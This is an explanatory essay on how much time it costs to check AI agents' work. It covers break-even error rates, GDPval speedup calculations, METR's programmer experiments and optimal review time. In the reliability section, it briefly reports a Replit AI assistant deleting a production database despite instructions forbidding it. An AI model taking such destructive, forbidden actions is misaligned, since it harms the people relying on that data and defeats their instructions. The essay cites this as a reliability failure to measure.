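# The cost of checking AI agents' work and how it changes with their error rate

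## What checking an agent's work costs

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to act as well as answer. It can run code, search a database, fill in a spreadsheet or send an email, so people give it whole tasks and get finished work back. Some of that work contains mistakes, so somebody usually has to read it, test it and sometimes repair it before anyone relies on it. This takes up time that the agent was supposed to save. As agents make fewer mistakes, checking time might not fall at the same rate, or at all, because a reviewer has to read even correct work to find out that it is correct.

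Manufacturers have tracked quality costs since the 1950s. In 1956, Armand Feigenbaum divided these into spending on preventing defects, inspecting for them, fixing the ones the factory finds, and making good the ones customers find. Nearly the same categories apply to AI agents' work, with waiting time added.

### One brief from start to finish

Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, uses the example of an analyst in *Counting the Bandages* to ask how much time AI assistance really saves. The analyst needs a one-page brief on three companies, giving revenue, net income and operating margin for each, all from official filings. Without AI, the brief takes her 90 minutes, which is the unaided time, H.

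If she gives the job to an agent, she first has to specify it: which companies, which quarter, what counts as operating margin. This takes P minutes. If she spends too little time on it, she tends to lose time later. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) shortened the task descriptions in *GDPval*, OpenAI's collection of realistic office tasks from 44 occupations, to 42% of their original length on average. The work of the model GPT-5 got worse because it had difficulty inferring the missing context. A vague request also makes the review harder. Clifford, the technical head of a company that sells agent tools, points out in *Agentics* that nobody can verify a piece of software without knowing what its author intended. The same is true of a brief. Bigger jobs also have to be divided into pieces that an agent can manage, which Liang (2026) counts separately in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, but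 a one-page job doesn't need this step.

Then she waits for L minutes, which is often a short time. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn of its coding agent, Claude Code, lasts about 45 seconds, though by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. The analyst loses working time only if she can't do something else while she waits. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the research organisation METR labelled screen recordings from 74 programming tasks, minute by minute. Developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing. Their screens were also idle somewhat more. The tools were from early 2025, but the same categories of activity still apply.

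Next comes review. The analyst spends V minutes comparing the draft with the filings, and she spends them whether or not there is anything to find. Lijo treats this as a search: if the draft contains a defect, the time she needs to find it varies at random around a mean of κ minutes, and her chance of having found it after V minutes is

$$s(V) = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa}.$$

The formula fits a reviewer who searches steadily without knowing where the fault is. With κ = 5, five minutes of review find 63% of the defects, ten minutes find 86% and fifteen minutes find 95%, so the last few defects take the longest to find. For larger tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues timed experts grading deliverables that take a professional 404 minutes on average to produce, and the grading took 109 minutes. Those experts were ranking several versions against each other, so their time is only a proxy for that of an ordinary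 review.

A defect that she finds takes R minutes to repair. For a wrong figure in the brief, R = 10, which covers looking up the right figure, correcting it and redoing whatever depended on it. A defect that she misses goes out with the brief, and somebody later spends c minutes dealing with the consequences. Here c = 600, or ten hours. Lijo chose these values as an illustration and did not measure any of them in human reviewers. In particular, c depends on who reads the brief and what they do with it.

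### The sum

Let q be the error rate, the share of drafts with a defect that the task's owner would send back. The expected cost of one delegated task, in minutes, is then

$$C = P + L + V + q\,s(V)\,R + q\,\bigl(1 - s(V)\bigr)\,c.$$

The analyst pays P, L and V on every task. She pays for repair only when she finds a defect in the draft, and someone pays c only when she misses one. So for a given amount of review, the last two terms shrink in proportion to q, and the first three don't change.

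However, V is a choice, and most of the difficulty comes from this. An analyst who hears that the agent has improved may decide to check less, and V then depends on q through her judgment. The sum doesn't require her to check less, and her belief about q may be wrong.

Other accounts have the same structure. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) adds up the cost of execution, the cost of verification, and the cost of redoing the task multiplied by the chance that the AI fails and the worker notices. Patwardhan and colleagues add the model's running time, the expert's review time, and a full redo multiplied by the share of drafts that the expert rejects. For the brief, assuming a full redo would raise R from 10 to 90. Patwardhan and colleagues also omit c because they treat the experts' review as perfect, and they warn that they have left out the cost of catastrophic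 mistakes.

Lijo's version has its own simplifications. It allows at most one defect that matters per draft, though real briefs can have two wrong figures. It also treats every repair as sound and leaves out false alarms, where a reviewer "fixes" a figure that was right.

### Minutes of review and total cost

In Lijo's story about the brief, two analysts review a draft with two wrong figures. One checks the draft against the filings, fixes both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The careless analyst reads it, likes it and finishes in six. Adding c brings the careless analyst's total to 606 minutes, even if the client finds both errors at once and untangles them together.

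Review labour and total cost can therefore move in different directions, and a claim about one is easy to misread as a claim about the other. The numbers for the brief, which leave out P and L because they are the same in every column, show how this happens.

| Minutes per brief | q = 10%, ten-minute review | q = 1%, ten-minute review | q = 10%, no review | q = 1%, no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
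| Review | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected repair | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected downstream cost | 8.1 | 0.8 | 60 | 6 |
| Total | 19.0 | 10.9 | 60 | 6 |

Suppose the agent's error rate falls tenfold and the analyst keeps reviewing as before. Repair and downstream costs also fall tenfold, but the total cost falls by less than half because her review labour stays the same. If she stops reviewing at an error rate of 10%, her workload drops by eleven minutes but the total cost triples. If she stops at 1%, both her workload and the total cost fall, because ten minutes of review costs more than the defects it would catch. The checking break-even, q†, is the error rate below which review costs more than it saves.

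The delegation break-even is the acceptance rate below which reviewing and repairing drafts takes so long that the analyst would be better off writing the brief herself. A fair comparison should also include the cost of the mistakes people make when they do the work by hand. Patwardhan and colleagues say that their estimates include neither the time to review the human expert's version nor the chance that it is not good enough.

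The analyst bears V, but c usually falls on someone else. Huang and colleagues model the cost of a failed task separately for the worker and the institution. In their worked example, a failure costs the worker 6 units and the institution 12, and their model allows delegation to benefit the worker while harming the institution. By this arithmetic, an analyst who bears none of c has no reason to check anything. A drop in a firm's review labour might therefore mean that the agents improved, or that the people who decide how much to check don't bear the cost of the errors they miss.

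### Checking a brief and certifying an agent

When the analyst checks a brief, she learns whether it is fit to send but very little about the next one. To stop checking responsibly, she needs evidence about the agent. She gets it through certification, in which someone audits a sample of the agent's drafts and shows, at a stated confidence, that its error rate on this kind of task is below some limit. She can then send drafts unread, accepting that a few will be wrong.

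The two activities can look identical from outside, since in both a person compares figures with filings. In an experiment with AI reviewers, Lijo had one model check 20 briefs that another model had drafted. The reviewer had no information about the drafter's record, so it looked up every line of every brief, and it corrected nothing. The drafter made no errors in any of the 140 briefs it wrote across the study. Only the tally over many briefs could have revealed that the checking was unnecessary.

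When an agent makes fewer errors, searching any particular draft for them is less worthwhile, but proving that the error rate is below a stricter limit takes more clean drafts. The proof applies only to the kind of work sampled, so clean quarterly filings don't establish that an agent can be trusted with loan contracts. Liang makes a related point about trust in general, that people need experience in proportion to the size of the work before they can calibrate their trust.

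### Why one error rate is too few

Using a single q means treating all defects alike, which keeps the algebra short but leaves out differences that would change what a sensible reviewer does.

The most obvious is severity. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate how bad GPT-5's work was in cases where another expert had preferred a human's. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that were catastrophic, a category that covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new graders preferred the model's version. A count of lost comparisons is therefore a poor estimate of q, since an owner wouldn't send back work that is only slightly subpar. An average c can also mislead, even when q is right. If three defects in a hundred are each a hundred times as costly as each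 of the rest, those three account for about three quarters of the downstream cost, so it makes sense for a reviewer to look for them first.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on average success. In an average, a harmless formatting slip counts the same as a deleted file. One of their examples is an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They measure how often an agent breaks its constraints separately from how bad the breaches are, and they keep both out of their overall reliability score so that good averages elsewhere can't hide them. They also distinguish agents that fail predictably on certain tasks from agents that fail at random at the same rate. This difference affects V, because if all the errors are in operating margins, the analyst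 can check three figures and skip the other six.

Some errors are also harder to spot than others, and AI mistakes tend to look reasonable. In *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, the consultant John D. Cook gives the example of a model that names Chicago as the capital of Illinois but would never name Seattle. He treats the cost of an error and the cost of validation as separate axes, and the most troublesome errors are high on both. In his experiment, Lijo planted single wrong figures in drafts of the brief and limited how many lines of the filings the AI reviewer could look up. Across budgets of one to nine lookups, the reviewer caught 89% of the figures that belonged to another company, which can be spotted because they leave a duplicate on the page. For each of the other kinds, such as a figure from an old quarter or one with transposed digits, it caught between 44% and 67%.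 Each kind of defect therefore has its own κ, and the five minutes in the example is an average across the different kinds.

When a check has to happen depends on whether the action can be undone. A wrong figure in a draft does no harm until the analyst sends it, so there is time to catch it. If the agent emails the client itself, a later review can only discover the damage. Anthropic had Claude, its own model, classify 998,481 actions that agents took through its public interface. It found that 0.8% appeared to be irreversible and that a human appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. These percentages are for single actions, and a long task can easily run to a hundred. At that rate, a hundred actions include nearly one irreversible step on average.

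The same confusion of units affects q itself. If the agent gets each figure in a nine-figure brief wrong 1% of the time, independently, 8.6% of its briefs contain an error. In Liang's example, an agent that succeeds at 99% of its steps completes a 100-step task without error only 36.6% of the time, and one that succeeds at 95% does so only 0.6% of the time. These results depend heavily on the errors being independent. An agent that misreads which quarter the analyst wants will get all nine figures wrong together, so the same error rate per figure would affect far fewer briefs, with more errors in each. An error rate per step is therefore little help in estimating how many finished briefs need repair without the number of steps and how the errors cluster.

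### How the cost might move

Sources disagree about how checking changes as the error rate q falls. Lijo derives a smooth decline for a reviewer who weighs the stakes correctly. She cuts her checking time by the same number of minutes for every tenfold drop in q, until checking is no longer worthwhile. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a sudden drop instead. If errors don't spread from one action to the next, the lowest-cost policy is to review every action while the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and to review none once it doesn't. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) see no decline, arguing in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating work drops exponentially while the cost of verifying it stays tied to human time and experience.

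## When checking costs more than the work it saves

A reviewer who can choose how much to check might check less as the agent improves. Many people can't or don't adjust how much they check, and they read every output before using it. For them, a lower error rate reduces the time spent on repairs but not the time spent reading. The agent's correct drafts have to save more time than it takes to read all the drafts, correct or not. If the agent is poor enough, they don't, and the job takes longer than doing it by hand.

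### The sum for one draft

Patwardhan and colleagues work this out for the office tasks in GDPval. An expert gives the task to a model, waits L minutes for a draft and reviews it for V minutes. With probability w she finds it good enough to use. Otherwise she throws it away and does the whole job herself, which takes H minutes. Her expected time is

$$T_1 = L + V + (1-w)H.$$

For H they used the times that experts reported for their own tasks, after other professionals in the same occupation had checked them. The average over 220 tasks was 404 minutes. For V they used 109 minutes, the average time that graders spent on a task the first time they saw it. GPT-5 finished 90 times faster than the experts, so L is about 4.5 minutes, and w is 39%, the rate at which graders favoured its work over the expert's. That gives

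$$4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes},$$

which is 1.12 times faster than working alone. The expert saves 44 minutes on a job of nearly seven hours. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval, which Lijo quotes, put frontier models at roughly 100 times the speed of experts. That figure covers only the 4.5 minutes.

She could also ask for another draft instead of giving up after one. If every draft has the same chance w of being good enough, she needs 1/w drafts on average, and each takes her L + V. Her expected time is then (L + V)/w, or 291 minutes for GPT-5, which is 1.39 times faster than working alone.

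The 1.39 depends on a second draft being as likely to succeed as the first, even though the first has just failed. Suppose instead that GPT-5 always succeeds on 39% of the tasks and never on the others. An expert who retries once before doing the task by hand then spends an average of 113.5 + 0.61 × (113.5 + 404), or 429 minutes, which is longer than the 404 minutes it takes without the model. Real tasks presumably lie somewhere between the two cases. Patwardhan and colleagues think that their formula, if anything, understates the time the model saves, because an expert who has seen one failure can write a better prompt and review the next draft faster.

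### The delegation break-even

Delegating saves time when T₁ is less than H. Subtracting H from both sides and rearranging gives

$$w > \frac{L+V}{H}.$$

With GPT-5's numbers, the right-hand side is 113.5/404, or 28%, which is the break-even point for delegation. Retrying doesn't change this threshold, because (L + V)/w is less than H under exactly the same condition. More tries only increase the gain or loss expected from one try.

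Not all of the four OpenAI models that Patwardhan and colleagues timed would have saved an expert time. GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5%. An expert who tried it once and then did the failed tasks herself would have worked at 0.87 times her unaided speed. If she had kept asking until she got a usable draft, she would have worked at 0.46 times that speed, more than doubling the time the job took. With a win rate of 29.1%, o4-mini would have made her slightly faster, at 1.02 times her unaided speed. All of the models produced drafts in minutes, and GPT-4o was the fastest, but most of its drafts were unusable, and checking them would have taken more time than the usable ones saved.

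The threshold is a little lower when measured in money. The average task costs $361 in expert time to do and $86 to review, so the break-even point is about 24%. The model's fee for a draft, under a dollar for GPT-5, hardly affects it.

The 28% is an average over very different jobs. The tasks range from half an hour to 100 hours, and the models' win rates are highest on tasks of up to two hours and fall as the tasks get longer. The acceptance rate and the ratio of review time to unaided time differ for each kind of task. An expert who knew both could delegate only the tasks whose acceptance rate is above break-even, and would save more than the average suggests. The analyst's 90-minute brief takes ten minutes to review and perhaps five minutes to specify and wait for. If she has to rewrite a failed brief from scratch, the break-even acceptance rate is 15/90, or 17%.

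The GDPval formula leaves out the time spent specifying the job (P in the earlier sum) because the tasks came with instructions already written. Adding it gives a break-even of (P + L + V)/H. GPT-5's saving of 44 minutes therefore disappears if explaining the task takes the expert more than 44 minutes beyond the time she would have spent working out what was wanted anyway.

### The ceiling

Setting w to 100% gives the largest speedup any model can provide while a person reviews everything. The expert still spends 109 minutes reading, so even with instant drafts she can work at most about 3.7 times faster (404/109). Adding GPT-5's 4.5 minutes lowers the limit to 3.56.

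In Lijo's general version, the speedup can never exceed H/(P + L + V), whatever the error rate and however good the reviewer is at finding defects. He compares this limit to Amdahl's law in computer design, under which the part of a job that a faster machine can't speed up limits the speedup of the whole. The same ratio determines both the limit and the break-even success rate. If checking takes 28% as long as the work itself, the agent has to succeed more than 28% of the time to be worth using, and a perfect agent makes the work 1/0.28, or about 3.6, times as fast. Making the outputs quicker to check improves both numbers, which don't depend on the agent's accuracy.

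### How firm the numbers are

The 109 minutes is grading time, used here as an estimate of review time, and it could be too high or too low. Someone who wrote the request and has only one draft to check should be faster than a grader ranking several. But a grader can rank two reports without finding every wrong figure in them, while someone about to send a report to a client has to look for them all. If review took half as long as grading, the break-even would fall to about 15%, GPT-5's speedup with one try would rise to 1.32, and the ceiling would double.

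The time lost to a failed draft matters more. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the expert discards the draft and starts over. If she can instead repair it in R minutes, R replaces H in the last term of the formula. Lijo uses this to bound the result: GPT-5 makes the work 1.12 times faster if failed drafts are fully redone and 3.56 times faster if repairs take no time. If a repair takes half the unaided time, the work is 1.71 times faster. Once the average repair takes less than about 290 minutes, or 72% of H, delegation saves time even if every draft needs repair. The 28% break-even therefore applies only when failed drafts must be redone from the beginning.

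How often that happens depends on the kind of mistake. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort lost mainly because of formatting errors, many of which take minutes to fix. Gemini and Grok often promised a file and didn't deliver it, or ignored the reference data, which left little to repair. Some of the formatting errors were avoidable. When the researchers told GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting them, its win rate rose by five percentage points. By their formula, that saves 20 minutes of an expert's time per task.

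An expert might also accept a draft that lost the comparison. If she redid only the losing drafts that were bad or catastrophic, about 29% of them, she would redo about 18% of GPT-5's work instead of 61%, and the speedup with one try would be about 2.2 instead of 1.12. This estimate is rough, but it probably describes an ordinary office better, since few people redo seven hours of work because a colleague might have done it slightly better.

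### Newer models in the same formula

Win rates have risen a lot since GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 won or tied against professionals 70.9% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues puts the best model at roughly 74%. All of these rates are far above the break-even.

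The newer models may also take longer to produce a draft. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 as more than 11 times faster than the experts, so a draft could take up to 37 minutes. The table uses 37 minutes for GPT-5.2 and also for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI published no time for the latter. All rows are based on a review time of 109 minutes and a full redo of any failed draft.

| Model | Acceptance rate | Expected minutes, one try | Speed relative to working alone | Review as a share of the minutes |
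|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 | 0.87 | 24% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 398 | 1.02 | 27% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 373 | 1.08 | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 | 1.12 | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 263 | 1.53 | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 207 | 1.95 | 53% |
| A model that never fails | 100% | 146 | 2.77 | 75% |

The speedups would be higher if the new models were as quick as GPT-5, or if the expert could do other work while she waited. At 4.5 minutes per draft, GPT-5.2 would reach a speedup of 1.75 and GPT-5.5 would reach 2.3.

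Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the share of rejected drafts fell from 61% to 15%, but the expert's expected time fell by less than half. Most of the remaining time is spent on review, so further progress saves less. Halving the rejection rate again would save the expert another 30 minutes, and halving it once more would save 15. When the expert reviews every draft, the total time falls linearly with the rejection rate, but never below the time needed to read a good draft.

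The acceptance rates depend on whether ties are counted. Patwardhan and colleagues define w as the share of drafts that graders rated better than the expert's, but their 39% for GPT-5 appears to include ties, since OpenAI's later table lists it at 38.8% for wins and ties together and 35.5% for clear wins. The difference hardly matters for GPT-5, but GPT-5.2 won outright in only 49.8% of comparisons, and using that as its acceptance rate would lower its speedup from 1.53 to 1.16. Counting ties still seems right, because a draft as good as a professional's own work is normally good enough to use.

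The series stops at GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which covers the next model, lists an Elo rating on a related test, GDPval-AA. Elo ratings, also used in chess, rank competitors against each other and don't translate into a share of drafts that a professional would accept. The benchmark tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* have no GDPval win rate at all. Higher win rates would change the formula's result little in any case, since even a perfect score would only move an expert who reviews everything to the last row of the table. A measurement of how long people take to review these drafts in practice would help her more now.

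### Corrections word by word, and work that needs a full recheck

People who correct machine translations or automatic transcripts rarely throw a draft away. They fix it one word at a time, so their break-even point is an error rate per word rather than a share of failed drafts. To illustrate with invented round numbers, suppose an hour of speech contains 9,000 words and a typist needs 240 minutes to transcribe it from scratch. Checking a machine transcript against the recording takes her 80 minutes, plus five seconds to correct each wrong word. She breaks even when the corrections add up to 160 minutes, which happens at 1,920 wrong words, or 21% of the total. If each correction takes ten seconds, she breaks even at about 11%. Even a flawless transcript would take her 80 minutes to check, so she can work at most three times as fast as she would unaided.

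She also can't tell at the start whether correcting a transcript will save time. She has to correct some of it to find out, which uses up part of the time she hoped to save.

Legal work comes closer to the point where using an agent saves nothing. A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for every citation in it, so she has to open each cited case and confirm that it exists and supports the point, even if the agent seldom invents a case. If a full check takes as long as doing the research herself, (L + V)/H reaches 100% and no agent is accurate enough to be worth using.

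The weak point of this argument is its assumption that checking takes as long as doing the work. Finding the right case usually takes longer than confirming that a given case is the right one, and the agent also writes the text. Suppose a memo takes the lawyer six hours, four for finding and reading the authorities and two for writing. If she can read the cited cases and check the draft in three hours, the break-even is 50% and a perfect agent doubles her speed. That is worse than GDPval's average, but the agent can still save her time. The argument is much stronger for omissions. If the agent has missed a decision that goes against her client, she can't see that from the draft, and to rule it out she would have to repeat the search.

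Lijo's AI reviewer went beyond that limit by checking every line of 20 briefs that had no errors. He also had the reviewing model write the briefs alone, and it made no errors either. Drafting and reviewing cost 2.2 times as much as using that model alone and took 3.2 times as long. A better drafter couldn't have helped, because most of the job was looking up the figures.

### METR's experiment with programmers

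GDPval's speedups come from a formula. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* instead reports an experiment by METR, in which 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects did their own work with and without AI. The developers listed 246 pieces of work they already meant to do, splitting big ones into tasks of an hour or two, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each task, and the developers recorded their time. The experiment ran from February to June 2025.

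In METR's study, tasks took developers 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Screen recordings showed extra time spent prompting, waiting and reviewing, which is consistent with checking and correcting using up the time AI saved. The recordings don't prove this, because they can't separate the review a task needed from the review the AI's mistakes caused.

Another partial measure is the time developers spend fixing work after someone else reviews it. When a developer submits a change to an open-source project, another member reads it and may ask for fixes. In METR's data for 230 of the tasks, Lijo found that developers spent 14.9 minutes on such fixes when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they couldn't. The difference could easily be chance, because its interval runs from 0.6 minutes less to 12.1 minutes more with AI. If it is real, developers submitted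 slightly worse work when they could use AI, as well as taking longer over it.

The developers were allowed to use AI but didn't have to. If they had known the break-even point for each task, they would have used the tools only where they helped, and having access to them wouldn't have slowed the work down. The slowdown therefore suggests that they misjudged the break-even point. Their own estimates support this, since, as Lijo notes, they were wrong about their speedup by about 40 percentage points. In terms of the formula, they overestimated w or underestimated L + V, even after finishing the task.

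Lijo re-ran the analysis from METR's published data and reproduced the 19% slowdown exactly. When he compared total hours on the same tasks instead, he got 24%. METR's method averages the proportional change on each task, so a small task counts as much as a large one, while comparing total hours gives large tasks more weight. The two methods can even disagree about whether AI saves time. If AI doubles the time for a half-hour task and takes a tenth off a ten-hour task, the average proportional change is a slowdown, but total time falls by half an hour. In METR's data, the gap seems to come from times varying more with AI, not from task length. A few tasks that took very long raise the total more than they raise the typical ratio. The 24% is the better measure of how much the tools added to a project's total hours.

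Two of his other results weaken the finding. With only 16 developers, the interval depends on the statistical method, and the method he prefers for small groups gives a range from 0.2% faster to 41.6% slower, which just includes no effect. And because no developer did the same task twice, the share of tasks on which AI saved time could be anywhere from 3% to 82%. So the experiment is decent evidence that these developers were slower on average with early-2025 tools, but it provides almost no evidence about which tasks were below the break-even point.

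Some workflows take longer with AI but are still worthwhile. Lijo lists a trial in which physicians with AI took about two minutes longer per case and scored 6.5% higher on their reasoning. He also examines a case in which management consultants were faster but less accurate with AI, on a problem that researchers had picked because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants who had the model and a short introduction to prompting finished in 26 minutes instead of 38, but only 60% got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without it. They saved 11.5 minutes each and produced about 25 more wrong answers per hundred. Using the model therefore saves time overall only if someone can catch and undo each additional wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

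### The follow-up of 2026

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Fifty-seven developers worked on more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first study took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR warns against taking at face value the result that the returning developers crossed the break-even point in less than a year. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some of them declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. One participant finished none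 of the tasks on which he couldn't use AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others.

Most of these problems hide gains, because the missing tasks are those AI helps with most. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound for these developers, and that AI likely sped them up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, arrives at a speedup of about 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that lean high, so the figure is a guess at how much selection could matter, not a best estimate.

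Agents also made time measurements less reliable, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. This raises the question of whether to count L in the GDPval formula. A developer who keeps several agents busy spends no time waiting but still has to review everything they send back, one piece at a time.

The change of sign fits the break-even calculation, as one would expect when acceptance rates rise. The developers' refusal to hand over certain tasks also fits, if they had learned which ones are worth delegating. Neither finding shows that programming in general has passed the break-even point, and all of this research predates the models of spring and summer 2026.

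### Surveys and vendors' figures

The figures that companies publish about themselves are easier to find but less reliable. OpenAI reports that the average ChatGPT Enterprise user says AI saves them 40 to 60 minutes a day. The developers in METR's study also believed that AI was saving them time, but measurements showed that they took longer with it.

Vendors' figures can also point the other way. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from Faros AI, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. In its panel of 22,000 developers, individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster. This would be expected if agents write code faster than people can check it. But the teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and firms that adopted it may have changed much else at the same time.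 *Vibe Coding*'s claims are also worth checking against its sources, because it describes METR's follow-up as leaving the original developers' result "essentially unchanged", when METR's estimate for them went from 19% slower to 18% faster. And longer review times needn't mean more work for reviewers, since a code change may wait two days for a check that takes ten minutes.

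## How checking time falls as errors become rarer

In GDPval's formula, review takes 109 minutes per draft, however good the agent is. *Counting the Bandages*, an October 2026 preprint by Lijo that has not been peer reviewed, works out how much less a reviewer should read as drafts improve. It gives the strongest argument that checking time falls smoothly, and its algebra is short enough to check by hand.

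### Searching for something that may not be there

The formula for the chance of finding a defect in V minutes, 1 − e^(−V/κ), comes from naval search in the Second World War. The mathematician Bernard Koopman described the theory in a confidential report for the US Navy in 1946 and published a reworked version in *The Theory of Search* (1957). Under the formula, a lookout who hasn't yet spotted the target has the same chance of spotting it each minute, about 18% if κ is five minutes.

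Koopman asked how best to divide a limited amount of searching among several areas. The best way is to search only the areas where the target is likely enough to be, and to leave each with the same chance of still containing it. Lijo treats a whole draft as one area.

### When to stop reading

After V minutes of review, a share q·e^(−V/κ) of all drafts contain a defect that the analyst hasn't found. Another minute finds about 1/κ of those defects. Each one costs R minutes to repair now instead of c minutes later, so finding it saves c − R. The next minute of review is therefore worth

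$$\frac{q\,e^{-V/\kappa}\,(c-R)}{\kappa}$$

minutes, and she should continue for as long as this is more than one. Setting it equal to one gives the best review time:

$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}.$$

If q is below the checking break-even, q†, even the first minute of review takes more time than it saves, so the best review time is zero. For the brief, with κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the break-even is 5/590, or about 0.85%. At an error rate of 10%, the analyst's first minute of review saves nearly twelve minutes, and after 12.3 minutes another minute saves only about a minute.

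| Error rate | Best review time (minutes) | Expected repair | Expected downstream cost | Total | Briefs sent out with a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 25.8 | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 18.3 | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 | 0.2 | 5.1 | 11.6 | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.5% |

The exact review time hardly matters when the error rate is near break-even. At a 1% error rate, the ideal 50-second review saves the analyst only about four seconds overall compared with sending the brief unread, whereas at 10% she would lose 42 minutes by skipping the review.

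### The same saving for every tenfold improvement

Review time falls with the logarithm of the error rate. Each tenfold drop in that rate, whether from 30% to 3% or from 10% to 1%, saves κ ln 10, or about 2.3κ. For the brief, that is 11.5 minutes.

Benchmarks usually report accuracy, which makes these equal steps look unequal. Suppose a mistake in the brief caused a loss of about 5,000 minutes, or two working weeks, so that q† was 0.1%. Raising the agent's accuracy from 90% to 99% would then save 11.5 minutes of review, and so would raising it from 99% to 99.9%, although the second gain is less than one percentage point.

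The same law can also look like a sudden drop. With the original costs, reducing the error rate from 30% to 10% saves the analyst 5.5 minutes. Reducing it from 3% to the break-even rate, a difference of about two points, saves 6.3 minutes and ends the review. On a chart of review time against accuracy, the line falls slowly for a long way and then steeply just before it reaches zero. Distinguishing a logarithmic fall from a real jump therefore requires measurements at several low error rates.

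The saving also disappears if the stakes rise as the agent becomes more reliable. V* depends on the error rate multiplied by c − R, so a tenfold increase in the loss from a mistake roughly cancels a tenfold fall in errors. If the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and the firm then gives it briefs on which a mistake loses 6,000 minutes, the best review time is 12.4 minutes, almost exactly what it was before.

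### Faster work with the same number of mistakes

In the first four rows of the table, the share of briefs that go out with a defect stays at 85 in every 10,000. The analyst stops checking when the chance that a defect remains has fallen to q†, whatever it was at the start, and she reaches that point sooner with a better agent. Until the agent is good enough to go unchecked, its improvement saves her time but doesn't reduce the share of faulty briefs the client receives. If she uses the saved time to produce more briefs, the number of faulty ones goes up.

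A constant rate of escaped defects makes client complaints a poor guide to how good an agent is. The constant rate is a prediction that assumes the analyst adjusts her review exactly as the formula requires, and Lijo lists it among those he hasn't tested.

As long as she is still checking, quality improves when q† falls, either because mistakes become more expensive or because defects become easier to find. If the agent links each figure to its source line in the filing, and this halves κ to 2.5 minutes, q† drops to 0.42% and half as many faulty briefs go out. At an error rate of 10%, review time also falls, from 12.3 to 7.9 minutes. At 1% it rises, from 0.8 to 2.1 minutes, because easier checking makes more checking worthwhile. The total cost falls in both cases. Lijo calculates that small reductions in κ shorten the analyst's working time only when the error rate is above about 2.8 times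 q†, or 2.3% for the brief at the original κ.

### The cost of misjudging the agent

The results so far assume that the analyst knows q. Suppose that the agent makes a mistake in 30% of its briefs but she believes it is 3%. She reviews each brief for 6.3 minutes instead of 17.8, and 8.5% of them go out with a mistake instead of 0.85%. She spends about 12 minutes less on each brief, counting the repairs she no longer makes. But once someone has dealt with the extra mistakes, each brief takes 33.5 minutes more in total than it would have if she had known the true rate.

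In general, a reviewer who thinks the agent is m times as reliable as it is cuts her review by κ ln m minutes and lets through m times as many defects. Catching those extra defects would have saved c − R minutes each. Since q†(c − R) equals κ by definition, they add κ(m − 1) to the cost of an average draft. Subtracting the review time she saved gives the net loss:

$$\kappa\,(m - 1 - \ln m).$$

The formula also applies to a reviewer who trusts the agent too little, for whom m is less than one. Overestimating the agent's reliability by a factor of ten loses 6.7κ, while underestimating it by the same factor loses 1.4κ, or 7 minutes for the brief. Overestimating is worse because escaped defects rise in proportion to the misjudgment, whereas wasted review time rises only with its logarithm. Small misjudgments matter little in either direction, and being wrong by a factor of two loses the analyst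 1.5 minutes if she is too trusting and one minute if she is too suspicious.

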